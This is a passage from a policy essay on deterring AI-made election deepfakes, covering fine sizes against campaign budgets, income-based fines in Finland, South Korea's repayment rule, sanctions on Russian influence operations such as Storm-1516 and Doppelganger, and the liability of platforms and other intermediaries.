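The share of wealth a fine takes is only a rough measure of how much it hurts. On the square-root scale from the earlier robocall example, a $10,000 fine lowers the consultant's score by 23.6 points and the donor's by 0.7. The donor would have to lose about $333,000 to be hurt as much as the consultant. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage losses as equally painful, the donor's matching fine would be $10 million. Both amounts are far more than $10,000, but nobody knows which scale fits a particular donor, so a legislature cannot calculate exactly what fine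 would hurt everyone equally.

Wealth also raises the amount a person would pay to win. A person with $50 million could pay $1 million for a seat, but a person with $50,000 could not, however much they wanted it. Because the deterrence model measures the gain, b, in money, b tends to be larger for rich people even if they want the seat no more than others do.

### Where certainty stops working

The certainty principle has an exception for offenders who can easily afford the penalty. The argument has four steps:

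1. An offender goes ahead if the gain is larger than the expected penalty, b > pF.
2. Certainty, p, cannot exceed 100%, so the expected penalty cannot exceed the fine, F.
3. Some offenders value the gain at more than the fine.
4. Those offenders go ahead even if punishment is certain.

If a cloned-voice call is worth $100,000 to a campaign, Louisiana's $2,500 fine would deter the campaign only if the chance of being fined were 4,000%. For South Korea's highest deepfake fine, 50 million won (about $35,000), the chance would have to be 286%. Both are impossible, so under either law a bigger enforcement budget would bring in more fines without deterring this campaign.

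The first step leaves out disgrace, which can deter a hired consultant even when the fine is small. The exception therefore covers only people who gain more than they lose from the fine and the disgrace together. Van Orden seems to be one. Donors who act through a committee with a bland name may be others, because few voters learn who they are.

Quick removal can make a modest fine enough to deter some of these offenders, because it reduces what they gain. A fine for each day or broadcast also helps, because it grows for as long as the campaign runs the ad, but neither measure works against a last-minute call.

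### Fines beside campaign budgets

Ad spending gives partial evidence of how many offenders value the gain at more than the fine. The Wesleyan Media Project counted at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads, backed by nearly $80 million in spending, or about $488,000 per ad. The table compares that average with the fines in several laws.

| Law | Fine | Share of the average spending on an AI ad |
|---|---|---|
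| Louisiana, unlabelled deepfake ad | Up to $2,000 | 0.4% |
| Louisiana, first undisclosed cloned-voice call | $2,500 | 0.5% |
| Maryland, deceptive deepfake | Up to $5,000 | 1% |
| South Korea, 90-day ban | Up to 50 million won (about $35,000) | 7% |
| Colorado, unlabelled deepfake with paid promotion | At least 10% of promotion spending | 10% |

The average is a rough measure because a few very expensive ads may account for much of the total. Louisiana, Maryland and South Korea also allow prison, which a rich offender cannot pay to avoid, so the fines understate the possible punishment wherever prosecutors would seek a prison term. In South Korea, however, the mayoral candidate in Ulsan got a fine of about $1,400.

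Campaign-finance law has had longer to adjust its fines to the sums at stake, and a recent Colorado case shows how far it has done so. Victor Marx, the Republican nominee for governor in 2026, accepted donations from 111 people that together exceeded the state's limit of $1,450 per person by about $78,000, according to CPR's *Victor Marx dinged for campaign finance violations* (2026). CBS Colorado's *Colorado candidate Victor Marx must return thousands of dollars in campaign contributions* reports that Marx had raised more than his two Republican opponents combined.

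State officials asked for a $51,427 fine against Victor Marx's campaign for governor, on top of the refunds, arguing that the campaign "had the benefit of the prohibited contributions" throughout a competitive primary (Woodruff, *Governor Candidate Victor Marx Facing Fines Over Fundraising Violations*, 2026). By early October, a hearing officer had called the scale of the violations unprecedented and imposed one of the largest fines in the state's history (Birkeland, *Victor Marx campaign receives one of the largest fines in state history*, 2026).

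By the state's figures, the campaign in effect borrowed $78,000 for the primary and would have paid $51,427 for the loan. That is a very high rate of interest, but a campaign might accept it if the money could decide a nomination. Marx may not have made this calculation. He was a first-time candidate, and his campaign said it had corrected the violations by refunding donors or crediting part of a gift to a spouse. The campaign's own disclosure reports listed the donations, so the case still shows that near-certain detection does not always prevent a violation.

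Other penalties in 2026 were smaller. Maine fined Bobby Charles, a Republican candidate for governor, nearly $23,000 over dozens of excessive donations (Shepherd, *Ethics panel fines Bobby Charles nearly $23K over illegal contributions*, 2026). The mayor of Portland, Oregon, was fined $526 for three donations above the city's cap (OPB, 2026). Left- and right-leaning groups spent more than $14 million on Colorado ballot-measure fights that year (Woodruff, *Millions in ‘dark money’ spent to influence votes on Colorado ballot measures*, 2026). The $51,427 that Colorado sought from Marx is about 0.4% of that sum.

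### When a fine becomes a price

A fine is a punishment for doing something that isn't allowed. If it is small and has no other consequences, people may start to see it as the price of being allowed to do it.

The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed there even after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

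Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the centre would eventually punish lateness, and concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation is especially worrying for election law. A campaign that does not know how regulators will treat deepfakes may be cautious, but a published minimum penalty of $100, as in Colorado, shows how lenient the punishment could be.

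The experiment covered ten centres in one city and tested only one very small fine, so it does not show that a larger one would also have backfired. Later evidence is mixed. *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?* (Holmås et al., 2010) found that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer where hospitals fined the local authorities responsible for their onward care. *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior* (Haselhuhn et al., 2012) found that customers of a video-rental chain returned films on time more often after paying a late fee. A large fee had more effect than a small one, but both effects wore off quickly. The speeding fines in Florida and Germany also reduced speeding.

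Nobody has measured whether small fines make campaigns more willing to deceive voters. This effect seems most likely under disclosure laws, because a campaign that leaves off the required label can see the fine as the price of an exemption. An escalating fine would be harder to see that way.

### Income-based speeding fines in Finland

A fine that rises with the offender's income should stay painful for the rich. Finland has used such day fines since 1921. *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026) tests how drivers respond to them.

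In Finland, driving 7 to 20 km/h over the limit brings a fixed fine of €140 to €200. Above 20 km/h, the police set a number of day fines according to the speed, usually 10 to 12 just past the threshold. With net monthly income Y and D dependants, one day fine is worth

(Y − 255)/60 − 3D euros.

A driver with no dependants who takes home €4,000 a month pays about €62 per day fine, or €624 for ten. The total has a minimum of €200 and no maximum. In 2019 the ice-hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen got a €120,680 speeding fine.

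Unlike the German motorway study, Kaila found no clustering just under the threshold, either in the speeds of all passing cars or in tickets from roadside cameras between 2018 and 2020. Even drivers in the top quarter of incomes, whose fines jump by about €500, showed none.

The threat of a higher fine at the threshold had no measurable deterrent effect, but receiving one reduced reoffending over the next six months. Kaila compared drivers caught just above the threshold, whose fines were about €204 higher on average, with similar drivers caught just below it. Within six months, 13.7% of the lower-fine group had committed another traffic offence. The rate in the higher-fine group was 2.2 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly 15%. After a year, the difference was about one point and no longer statistically significant.

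| Income group | Rise in the fine at the threshold | Change in reoffending within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | €52 | +0.1 points |
| Second quarter | €103 | −2.4 points |
| Third quarter | €187 | −2.8 points |
| Highest quarter | €499 | −4.5 points |

High earners account for most of the clear effect. Each extra €100 reduced their reoffending by about 0.9 points, slightly less than the overall average of 1.1, so they reoffended less because their fines were much larger, not because they were more sensitive to money. The estimates for separate income groups are imprecise, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Kaila also found no effect on accidents.

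Drivers might ignore the threshold because they do not know about it, or because watching the speedometer so closely is not worth the trouble. In the second case, a ticket would give them no new information and they would drive as before. Since they changed their behaviour, ignorance must be at least part of the explanation. Kaila proposes that drivers assume fines rise linearly with speed, and that an unexpectedly large ticket makes them expect a steeper increase.

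The study's findings are encouraging about the size of income-based fines, but discouraging about whether they deter people beforehand. Finns have lived with day fines for a century and newspapers regularly report the biggest ones, yet drivers still behaved as if the threshold did not exist. A new income-based election fine would be even less familiar. However, German drivers did respond to a simple, fixed schedule of fines, and campaigns usually have lawyers. An election authority could also write to each registered campaign before the vote with an estimate of the fine it would face, as the researchers in Afghanistan wrote to polling-centre managers.

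The effect may also have worn off by a campaign's next election, which is often two years later. The lesson would be more useful to consultants who work on elections every year.

### Penalties that grow with what is at stake

Day fines work best for people who break the law themselves and have a regular income, such as a well-paid consultant or an ordinary partisan. They work less well for a wealthy candidate, who may own $50 million in property and shares but declare a modest income, or for a candidate's committee, which has no salary. For campaigns, it makes more sense to scale the penalty to money spent, office won or public funds received.

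A fine based on spending has to outweigh the extra value of the deception, since the campaign could have spent the same money on an honest ad. Suppose a fake makes a $400,000 ad 50% more effective, which is worth $200,000 to the campaign. If the chance of being fined is 50%, the fine must be at least $400,000, the full cost of the ad. If the chance is 10%, it must be at least $2 million, five times the cost. Colorado's minimum fine of 10% of promotion spending would be $40,000 here, less than the $200,000 gain even if every offender paid it.

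Regulators and courts have imposed penalties close to this scale in campaign-finance cases. In September 2026, Georgia's ethics commission fined two Republican groups nearly $150,000, and one of them had received about $162,000 from a failed lender, according to Wickert's *Ethics Commission fines 2 groups linked to First Liberty nearly $150,000* (2026). Fox News reported that California settled a case over the 2012 elections by fining two groups $1 million and ordering two committees to pay the state $15 million. In 2016, a Washington State judge fined a trade association $18 million over a 2013 ballot campaign, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

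A large fine scaled to the offense can also fail before anyone pays it. Illinois officials found that the campaign fund of Don Harmon, the president of the state senate, had improperly collected about $4 million, and imposed a penalty of nearly $10 million. A hearing officer and the election board's attorney recommended upholding it, but the board deadlocked, according to NPR Illinois (2025). The penalty looks adequate at 2.5 times the excess money, but its deterrent value depends on the board's willingness to enforce it against a powerful politician.

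A fine set as a multiple of promotion spending would also be zero for a fake that cost nothing to distribute, such as a video that a candidate posts on a personal account. A law could instead base the fine on the campaign's total spending, perhaps 1% for a first offence and 5% for a repeat. A $10 million campaign would pay $100,000 and then $500,000.

Loss of office can deter wealthy candidates as well as others, because the risk needed to deter them does not depend on how much they value the seat. Suppose a fake raises a candidate's chance of winning from 45% to 50%, and a winner who used one loses the seat with probability p. The candidate's chance of winning and keeping the seat is then 50% × (1 − p), which falls below the honest 45% once p is above 10%. This holds whether the candidate values the seat at $1 million or $100 million. But if the fake raises the chance of winning from 20%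 to 50%, p must be above 60%, so loss of office is a weaker deterrent for candidates who are far behind. It does not deter a candidate who expects to lose even with the fake, and American states cannot apply it to congressmen such as Van Orden, because the Constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its own members' elections.

A requirement to repay public campaign money can apply to losers as well as winners. In South Korea, the state reimburses all eligible expenses of presidential candidates who win or get at least 15% of the vote, and their party must return the money if the candidate receives a final sentence of prison or a fine of at least 1 million won for an election offence. American campaigns mostly raise private money, so a repayment rule would recover little outside the states and cities with public financing.

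### Yoon Suk Yeol and 39.7 billion won

A South Korean case that did not involve AI shows how large such a sanction can be. Yoon Suk Yeol, who won the presidency for the People Power Party in March 2022, made two false statements during his campaign. He denied in a debate that he had introduced a lawyer to a former tax official, and he said in an interview that a party official had introduced him to a shaman and that he had never met the shaman with his wife.

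A Seoul court convicted Yoon on 27 July 2026 and sentenced him to 18 months in prison, suspended for three years. The Seoul High Court upheld the sentence on 4 November (Jung 2026, *Yoon loses appeal in election law case*). His lawyers said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which had not been reported to have ruled by early December. Even a suspended prison term voids an election victory once the judgment is final (Lee 2026, *Court upholds Yoon's sentence that could cost opposition party W39.7b*). The opposition party would then owe 39.7 billion won, about $27 million.

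The amount to be repaid is nearly 800 times South Korea's highest fine for an election deepfake. A 3% chance of having to repay it has an expected cost of about 1.2 billion won, which is 24 times the cost of the maximum deepfake fine if that fine were certain to be imposed. The repayment rule applies to election offences in general, so a deepfake conviction could trigger it. For a major party, the fine therefore adds very little to the expected penalty.

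The sanction was also slow. Prosecutors indicted Yoon in December 2025, almost four years after the statements, according to Yi's *Yoon Suk Yeol found guilty of violating election law* (2026). South Korean presidents are immune from most prosecutions while in office, which probably explains much of the delay. By then he had lost the presidency over his declaration of martial law in December 2024, so a final judgment would void his victory only retroactively, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-President Yoon faces election nullification over suspended election law sentence* (2026) notes. A court had already sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in a separate case, so a suspended sentence adds little to his own punishment.

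The cost would fall mainly on the party, which would give parties a reason to supervise their candidates. A party can hardly check every answer in a live debate, but it can check a video before the campaign publishes it, so repayment is a better fit for deepfakes than for the offence it is best known for.

Under the South Korean rule, a winning candidate fined 900,000 won keeps the victory and the public money, while one fined 1 million won loses both. Judges who find that excessive can set the fine just below the threshold. Andreoni predicted that heavy penalties would make convictions less likely, and this would be the same effect at sentencing. The High Court rejected this approach in Yoon's case, saying that lawmakers had decided what consequences a sentence brings and that judges should not let those consequences distort the sentence. Other judges may be less strict. A repayment that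 rises gradually with the gravity of the offence would remove the temptation.

### Proxies, proportion and political misuse

Wealthy offenders can let someone else take the blame. Alaska regulators found campaign-finance violations by groups that backed the repeal of ranked-choice voting and fined them. According to Stone (2025), the complainant warned that political players could "form a sham entity", break the rules and bankrupt it after the first complaint. The regulators conceded that dissolving the groups could make the fines harder to enforce but thought their order still served the public interest.

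Income-based fines could even encourage rich offenders to use proxies. Under the Finnish formula, an assistant who takes home €1,400 a month pays the €200 minimum for an offence that would cost a rich employer thousands, and the employer can reimburse the assistant. Scaled penalties therefore have to apply to whoever ordered and paid for the material, as the complainant in Alaska sought by asking for fines on the individuals behind the groups. Proving who gave the order requires payment records and witnesses, so harsher penalties are useful against hidden funders only if attribution also improves.

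Scaled penalties can also be out of proportion to the offence. If a $10 million campaign left a label off an ad, a fine of 5% of its spending would be $500,000, even if the ad misled nobody. The American ban on excessive fines also applies to the states, so courts would probably look at the harm as well as the offender's means. It would be safer to base the fine on the seriousness of the offence and then adjust it for wealth, as Finland does. Repayment can be harmful too. The People Power Party does not have enough cash to repay 39.7 billion won and might have to sell property, according to 박 (2026), in *397억 반납 현실화 우려 속… 국힘 ‘절윤’ 계기 삼나*. Crippling the main opposition party would punish many members and voters who had no part in the false statements.

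Finally, a penalty this large gives rival parties a strong financial interest in how quickly courts deal with each other's candidates. On the day of Yoon's first conviction, politicians from the ruling Democratic Party demanded immediate repayment, although the judgment was not final. The People Power Party replied that President Lee Jae-myung had an unfinished election-law case over false statements, and that the Democrats would owe 43.4 billion won if it ended in a qualifying sentence, as 라 (2026) reports in *尹 선거법 위반 '유죄'…與, 국힘 '397억 반환' 압박*. Legal deadlines for trials and appeals would reduce suspicion that the timing depends on who is in power, and an independent body could decide which cases to bring.

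## Offenders abroad and penalties on those who carry their material

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, a fake video on X accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual assault. It drew more than 1.3 million views, according to *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026). Within a day, Graphika, a company that analyses online influence campaigns, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. The accuser in the video had the name and face of a real former pupil, who says the claim is false. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026) describes similar misuse of real people against a second Democratic candidate.

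Investigators detected and attributed the material almost at once, which they usually cannot do with anonymous fakes. But its makers are presumably in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, so the later steps towards punishment almost always fail. Suppose a member of the operation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of standing trial, perhaps after travelling abroad. The expected time in prison is then less than two days for a five-year sentence and about a week for a twenty-year sentence. Better forensic work would not help much either, because investigators already know who is responsible.

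### Storm-1516 and the measures against it

Storm-1516 has been active since at least August 2023, according to a report from SGDSN, the French government's defence and security secretariat. VIGINUM, the SGDSN unit that tracks foreign interference online, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025. Of these, 35 attacked Ukraine or its leaders and at least 20 concerned elections in Europe or the United States. The operators use deepfakes, edited footage and amateur actors. In June 2024 people working with them registered a website that copied the one run by President Macron's coalition and offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" for their vote.

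Usually, a throwaway account or a paid stranger posts a fake, websites posing as news outlets republish it, and pro-Russian accounts then spread it widely.

The authorities know a good deal about who pays for these operations. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the U.S. Treasury reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, funded a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The center used AI tools to write false stories for a network of at least 100 websites. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation Storm-1516*, reports on files that hackers took from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia. The files confirm that the center financed him and show that an associate with reported GRU links regularly sent him proof of payment for his fake websites in 2022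 and 2023.

| Date | Measure | What the operation did next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Researchers at Clemson University identify the first videos | At least 12 operations against the US election, April to November 2024 |
| 1 November 2024 | US agencies blame Russia for a fake video of illegal voting in Georgia | Fakes before Germany's February 2025 election |
| 31 December 2024 | The US sanctions the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its director | More false stories about France, up to March 2025 |
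| 24 January 2025 | The news outlet CORRECTIV exposes the German campaign | Campaigns against Armenia from spring 2025 |
| 6 May 2025 | France publicly blames Russian actors | Fakes before Moldova's September 2025 election |
| December 2025 | Germany summons the Russian ambassador, the EU sanctions Dougan, and Britain sanctions the center and its founder | In 2026, fakes about the Baltic states, a French presidential hopeful and two German state elections |
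| 21 October 2026 | Graphika links the Talarico video to the operation | Fakes about two more Senate candidates by 2 November |
| 11 November 2026 | Journalists report on Dougan's hacked files | Too recent to tell |
| 16 November 2026 | The EU sanctions a correspondent of the Russian broadcaster RT, whom it accuses of amplifying the fakes | Too recent to tell |

The operation seems to have grown while these measures accumulated. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* counted five false stories about France, with 55.8 million views, from December 2024 to March 2025, up from one story with 845,000 views in the previous four months. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* counts 20 false claims and 194 million views between January 2025 and February 2026. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in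 Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025, or about three a month. VIGINUM's earlier count for all countries averages about four a month, though the two teams may count campaigns differently.

The other entries show the same persistence. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* documented the attacks on Moldova's governing party and its president. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) traced four falsehoods that spread between 30 July and 17 August 2026. The OECD's incident summary, *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), describes deepfakes of Raphaël Glucksmann. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that, in the American midterms, Storm-1516 dubbed synthetic voices over genuine local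 news broadcasts to smear Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) put Dougan on the sanctions list on 15 December 2025. Russia gave him a state medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*.

### Domain seizures and Doppelganger

The table contains no indictments or domain seizures because American prosecutors used those tools against other Russian operations. The best-documented seizure involved Doppelganger, which the Moscow contractor Social Design Agency runs for the Russian Presidential Administration. The agency's staff copied the websites of newspapers such as the *Washington Post* and bought social media ads, some AI-made, to attract readers. In September 2024, the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored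 Foreign Malign Influence Operation* announced the seizure of 32 Doppelganger domains.

DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) found 12 replacement sites, all created within a day. Most kept the old name with a different ending, such as .cc or .so, and they went on publishing at about the same rate as before. Denial-of-service sellers returned almost as quickly when police seized their sites.

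### Why continued activity does not prove failure

A measure works if the operation does less harm than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what Storm-1516 would have done without sanctions, and its activity depends heavily on the election calendar. Germany, Moldova and Armenia all held elections after the American sanctions. NewsGuard linked the rise in false stories about France to Macron's growing support for Ukraine. The operation's output could therefore have risen after the sanctions even if they kept it a third lower than it would have been without them.

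The counts also depend on how hard people look for them. VIGINUM detected more than 150 foreign operations of all kinds after March 2025, over twice as many as in the previous 18 months, but the agency was also more experienced by then.

An operation's output is also a poor measure of the harm it does. DFRLab found no evidence that many people shared or engaged with the articles on Doppelganger's replacement sites, partly because X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. The operation's managers could report the same number of articles to their client while reaching fewer readers.

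Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's Doppelgängers*, used hacked correspondence to show how this reporting worked. Staff at a Russian agency kept a folder of publications for the Presidential Administration. It covered a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought yachts, including both posts by American politicians repeating the story and attempts to debunk it. VIGINUM attributes a yacht story of this kind to Storm-1516, so either the two operations cooperated or one contractor took credit for another's work. Either way, public exposure apparently helped the staff show their client that someone had noticed them. Lyndell nevertheless concludes that the Doppelganger team has had more failures than successes.

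Some sanctions have interrupted the work. After Britain sanctioned the websites Euromore and Golos in December 2025, both stopped their regular operations, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*. By May 2026 Britain was sanctioning two successors, Euroview and Govorit. The original sites lost their names and presumably some of their audience, a real but minor setback for a state.

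None of this shows that the measures succeeded. The U.S. Treasury wrote that the goal of sanctions is to change behaviour rather than to punish, and by that standard the sanctions on Storm-1516 have failed so far. They may still have made the operation smaller or more expensive, but finding out would require a consistent measure of its reach, like the weekly attack counts researchers used to study the denial-of-service market.

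### Punishment by sanctions and indictments

Supporters can argue that sanctions deter through certainty rather than severity. A travel ban and an asset freeze are mild compared with prison, but a government can impose them on everyone it identifies, without a trial or an arrest. Britain sanctioned 49 employees of the Social Design Agency on a single day in May 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that the EU followed in November, sanctioning the agency and 24 of its staff, including caricaturists and a system administrator. A designer who would like to work in Berlin one day may hesitate to join an agency if everyone on its payroll is sanctioned.

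However, sanctions deter only people who want something the sanctioning countries can withhold. Dougan has not lived in the West since 2016 and cannot easily return. Many of the officials who order the campaigns are already under sanctions over the war in Ukraine, so another listing adds very little to what they stand to lose. Martin notes that 22 of the 24 employees were already under British sanctions, and that the agency had been under other EU sanctions since 2023.

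Indictments similarly restrict travel, because a person charged in the United States cannot safely visit countries that extradite there. Indictments also put evidence on the public record. The Doppelganger affidavit included the planners' meeting notes and project proposals, which showed platforms and journalists which methods to look for.

### Deterrence by denial

The American strategist Glenn Snyder distinguished in 1961 between deterring an attacker by threatening punishment and deterring one by making the attack unlikely to succeed. The second approach, deterrence by denial, suits offenders who are out of reach because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. In elections it includes removing fake accounts, warning voters early, and cutting off offenders' access to advertising, web hosting and AI tools.

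Suppose a fake costs $1,000 to make and place, and one in 20 reaches a million people, so each success costs $20,000 on average. If defenders halve the success rate, that rises to $40,000, which is still only about a twelfth of the average spending behind an AI-made American political ad in 2026. A government with a modest propaganda budget would not be deterred. But Storm-1516's fakes pass through three stages, and if defenders halve the chance of getting through each one, a success costs $160,000. Punishment is so unlikely because the chances of several steps multiply, and the same multiplication makes a campaign with several steps less likely to succeed.

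Some evidence suggests that denying offenders access to services raises their costs. According to the U.S. Treasury, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise built its own server for AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work. The server cost money, but it also got the center around the obstacle, which shows the limit of this approach. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes another Russian operation, which OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate material and write reports for their superiors. Losing those accounts was a nuisance, but the staff can translate with other software.

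Fact-checking also has limits. According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), Doppelganger's planners wanted "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information". Software that detects AI-made images will not catch a mostly accurate article on a copied newspaper site.

### Domestic accomplices and Tenet Media

Foreign operations often need people in the target country, who can be arrested, fined and sued. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that produced political videos. Just Security's *Shattering Illusions* identifies the company as Tenet Media. The company paid well-known conservative commentators, who said they had not known where the money came from. The operation did not need AI because it had real people with large audiences.

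The case is a limited model for punishing accomplices, because both defendants were in Russia. The indictment described the company's founders as knowing that their funders were Russian, but did not charge them. The company still closed within days, after YouTube removed its channel and the commentators lost their contracts. Exposure ended the domestic part of the operation without a conviction, but it could not end the part in Moscow.

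Prosecuting accomplices is also legally difficult. Americans are free to repeat Russian arguments. The usual charge, under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, is that someone worked for a foreign government without registering. Prosecutors have to prove that the person knew who the client was, and an accomplice can avoid knowing by not asking.

Minor accomplices may be easier to deter. CNN reported that an American influencer received $100 in 2024 for posting the fake video of illegal voting in Georgia. For a gain that small, a $10,000 fine deters a risk-neutral person even if only one in a hundred pays it. A duty to disclose paid political posts would avoid the question of what the influencer knew about the video, because the influencer certainly knows about the payment. The U.S. Treasury also mentioned, but did not name, a network of facilitators in the United States who received GRU money.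 Of those involved in the Storm-1516 case, they are the people a higher chance of prosecution could most plausibly affect.

### Who still tracks foreign operations

The United States has cut much of its capacity to find such people. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under the foreign-agents law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which would probably exclude a case like Tenet Media. That month the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect elections, put its disinformation staff on leave. The State Department closed its office on foreign information manipulation in April 2025, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that these units were wasteful or had helped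 to censor Americans.

Before the 2024 election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and CISA jointly blamed Russia for the Georgia video one day after it spread. Shalev found no comparable statement from any of them by the eve of the 2026 vote. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, described the Russian campaign to the press instead. Private researchers still identified the fakes quickly, but voters can more easily dismiss a warning that Russia is attacking Democrats when it comes from Democrats.

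The European Union and its members have built institutions and sanctions to counter foreign manipulation. France set up VIGINUM in 2021, and the EU's diplomatic service publishes regular reports on foreign manipulation. In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions regime for Russian destabilisation, which it extended to tangible assets in May 2025, according to EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*. Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation* reports that the list had grown to 69 people and 19 organisations before the additions of November 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to pool the countries' warnings. When France blamed Russia for Storm-1516, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) added that the platforms had been informed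 and had to take responsibility under EU law.

### Penalising intermediaries

Intermediaries are the platforms, telephone carriers, broadcasters, web hosts and software vendors that carry or produce material for others. A few platforms carry most of what voters see online. Intermediaries have registered offices, money to pay fines and a reason to stay in the country, which is why Lingo Telecom settled within months while Steve Kramer paid nothing.

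In 1986 the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out three conditions for holding gatekeepers, such as those who carry an offender's material, responsible for other people's offences. Ordinary penalties on the offender must be inadequate, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason of its own to intervene, and it must be able to stop the offence reliably at a reasonable cost. Foreign operations easily meet the first condition. Whether a gatekeeper can stop them reliably depends on whether the offender can go elsewhere.

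By that test, web hosts and domain sellers are weak gatekeepers. Qurium (2024) found that Doppelganger's suppliers kept creating new network providers, using companies registered in Britain and elsewhere. AI vendors are only slightly better placed, because the Moscow center could run its own server. The large platforms are much stronger gatekeepers, because an operation that wants to reach American or French voters has to use the platforms those voters use.

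Sanctions already penalise some intermediaries. Once the U.S. Treasury lists an organisation, nobody in the United States may provide it with money, goods or services. The Doppelganger seizure rested partly on this rule, because the domains served people already under sanctions. Eleven of the 12 replacement sites used Namecheap, an American company within reach of American law. The company presumably didn't know who its customer was. A duty to check the identity of customers who register copies of newspaper names would have been more useful here than sanctioning another target in Moscow.

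### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, 6% of 2024 revenue would be nearly $10 billion.

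The Act doesn't make false statements illegal, so a platform doesn't necessarily break it by leaving one Storm-1516 video online, but may do so if it has no working system for spotting coordinated fake accounts. The research group AI Forensics reported evidence of such gaps in April 2024, estimating that a pro-Russian campaign of Facebook ads had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany and that Meta had recognised fewer than a fifth of the ads as political.

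Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, against Meta over deceptive ads and disinformation in April 2024, and against TikTok in December 2024 after the cancelled Romanian election. It issued its first fine in December 2025, two years after the first case began. The Commission fined X €120 million for misleading paid "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of ads, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The fine was not for failing to remove election fakes, although outsiders need ad archives and data to find them.

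A maximum fine of 6% therefore has the same weakness as a long prison sentence that courts rarely impose. But the threat is more credible against a platform than it was against Kramer, because a company that expects to operate in Europe for decades will face the same regulator many times.

### What American law allows

Section 230, the liability shield that preempted California's takedown law, has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, sex trafficking, but none for state election laws. Repealing it would have a limited effect, because a platform still could not be liable for a post that the First Amendment allowed its author to write.

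Congress can still impose narrow duties. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress could conceivably impose a similar duty for false polling dates, since officials can check a date quickly and the category is small. A duty to remove misleading portrayals of candidates would face the same objections as the Californian laws.

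Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor the ads of legally qualified candidates, so penalising a station for airing a candidate's deepfake ad would punish it for obeying the law. The legal position of AI companies is less certain. Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, and many lawyers doubt that it covers a video a company's own model generated.

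### Do platforms remove too much?

The main objection to penalising platforms is that they will protect themselves by deleting lawful posts. The incentive is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that a post is illegal, F the penalty for leaving an illegal post online, and v what the post is worth to the platform. A platform that cares only about money removes the post when

qF > v, or q > v/F

If an average post earns a platform five cents and the penalty for carrying an illegal one is $1,000, the platform should remove any post with more than a 1-in-20,000 chance of being illegal. The author may value the post far more than that, but the platform doesn't bear the author's loss. Unlike a consultant with a $100,000 fee, the platform gives up almost nothing by complying, so even a rarely imposed penalty can change what it does.

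If the platform also owes a penalty W for removing a lawful post, it removes the post only when

q > (v + W)/(F + W)

If W is also $1,000, the threshold rises to about 50%. Penalties on platforms therefore need not cause over-removal if wrongly removing material and wrongly leaving it up are both costly.

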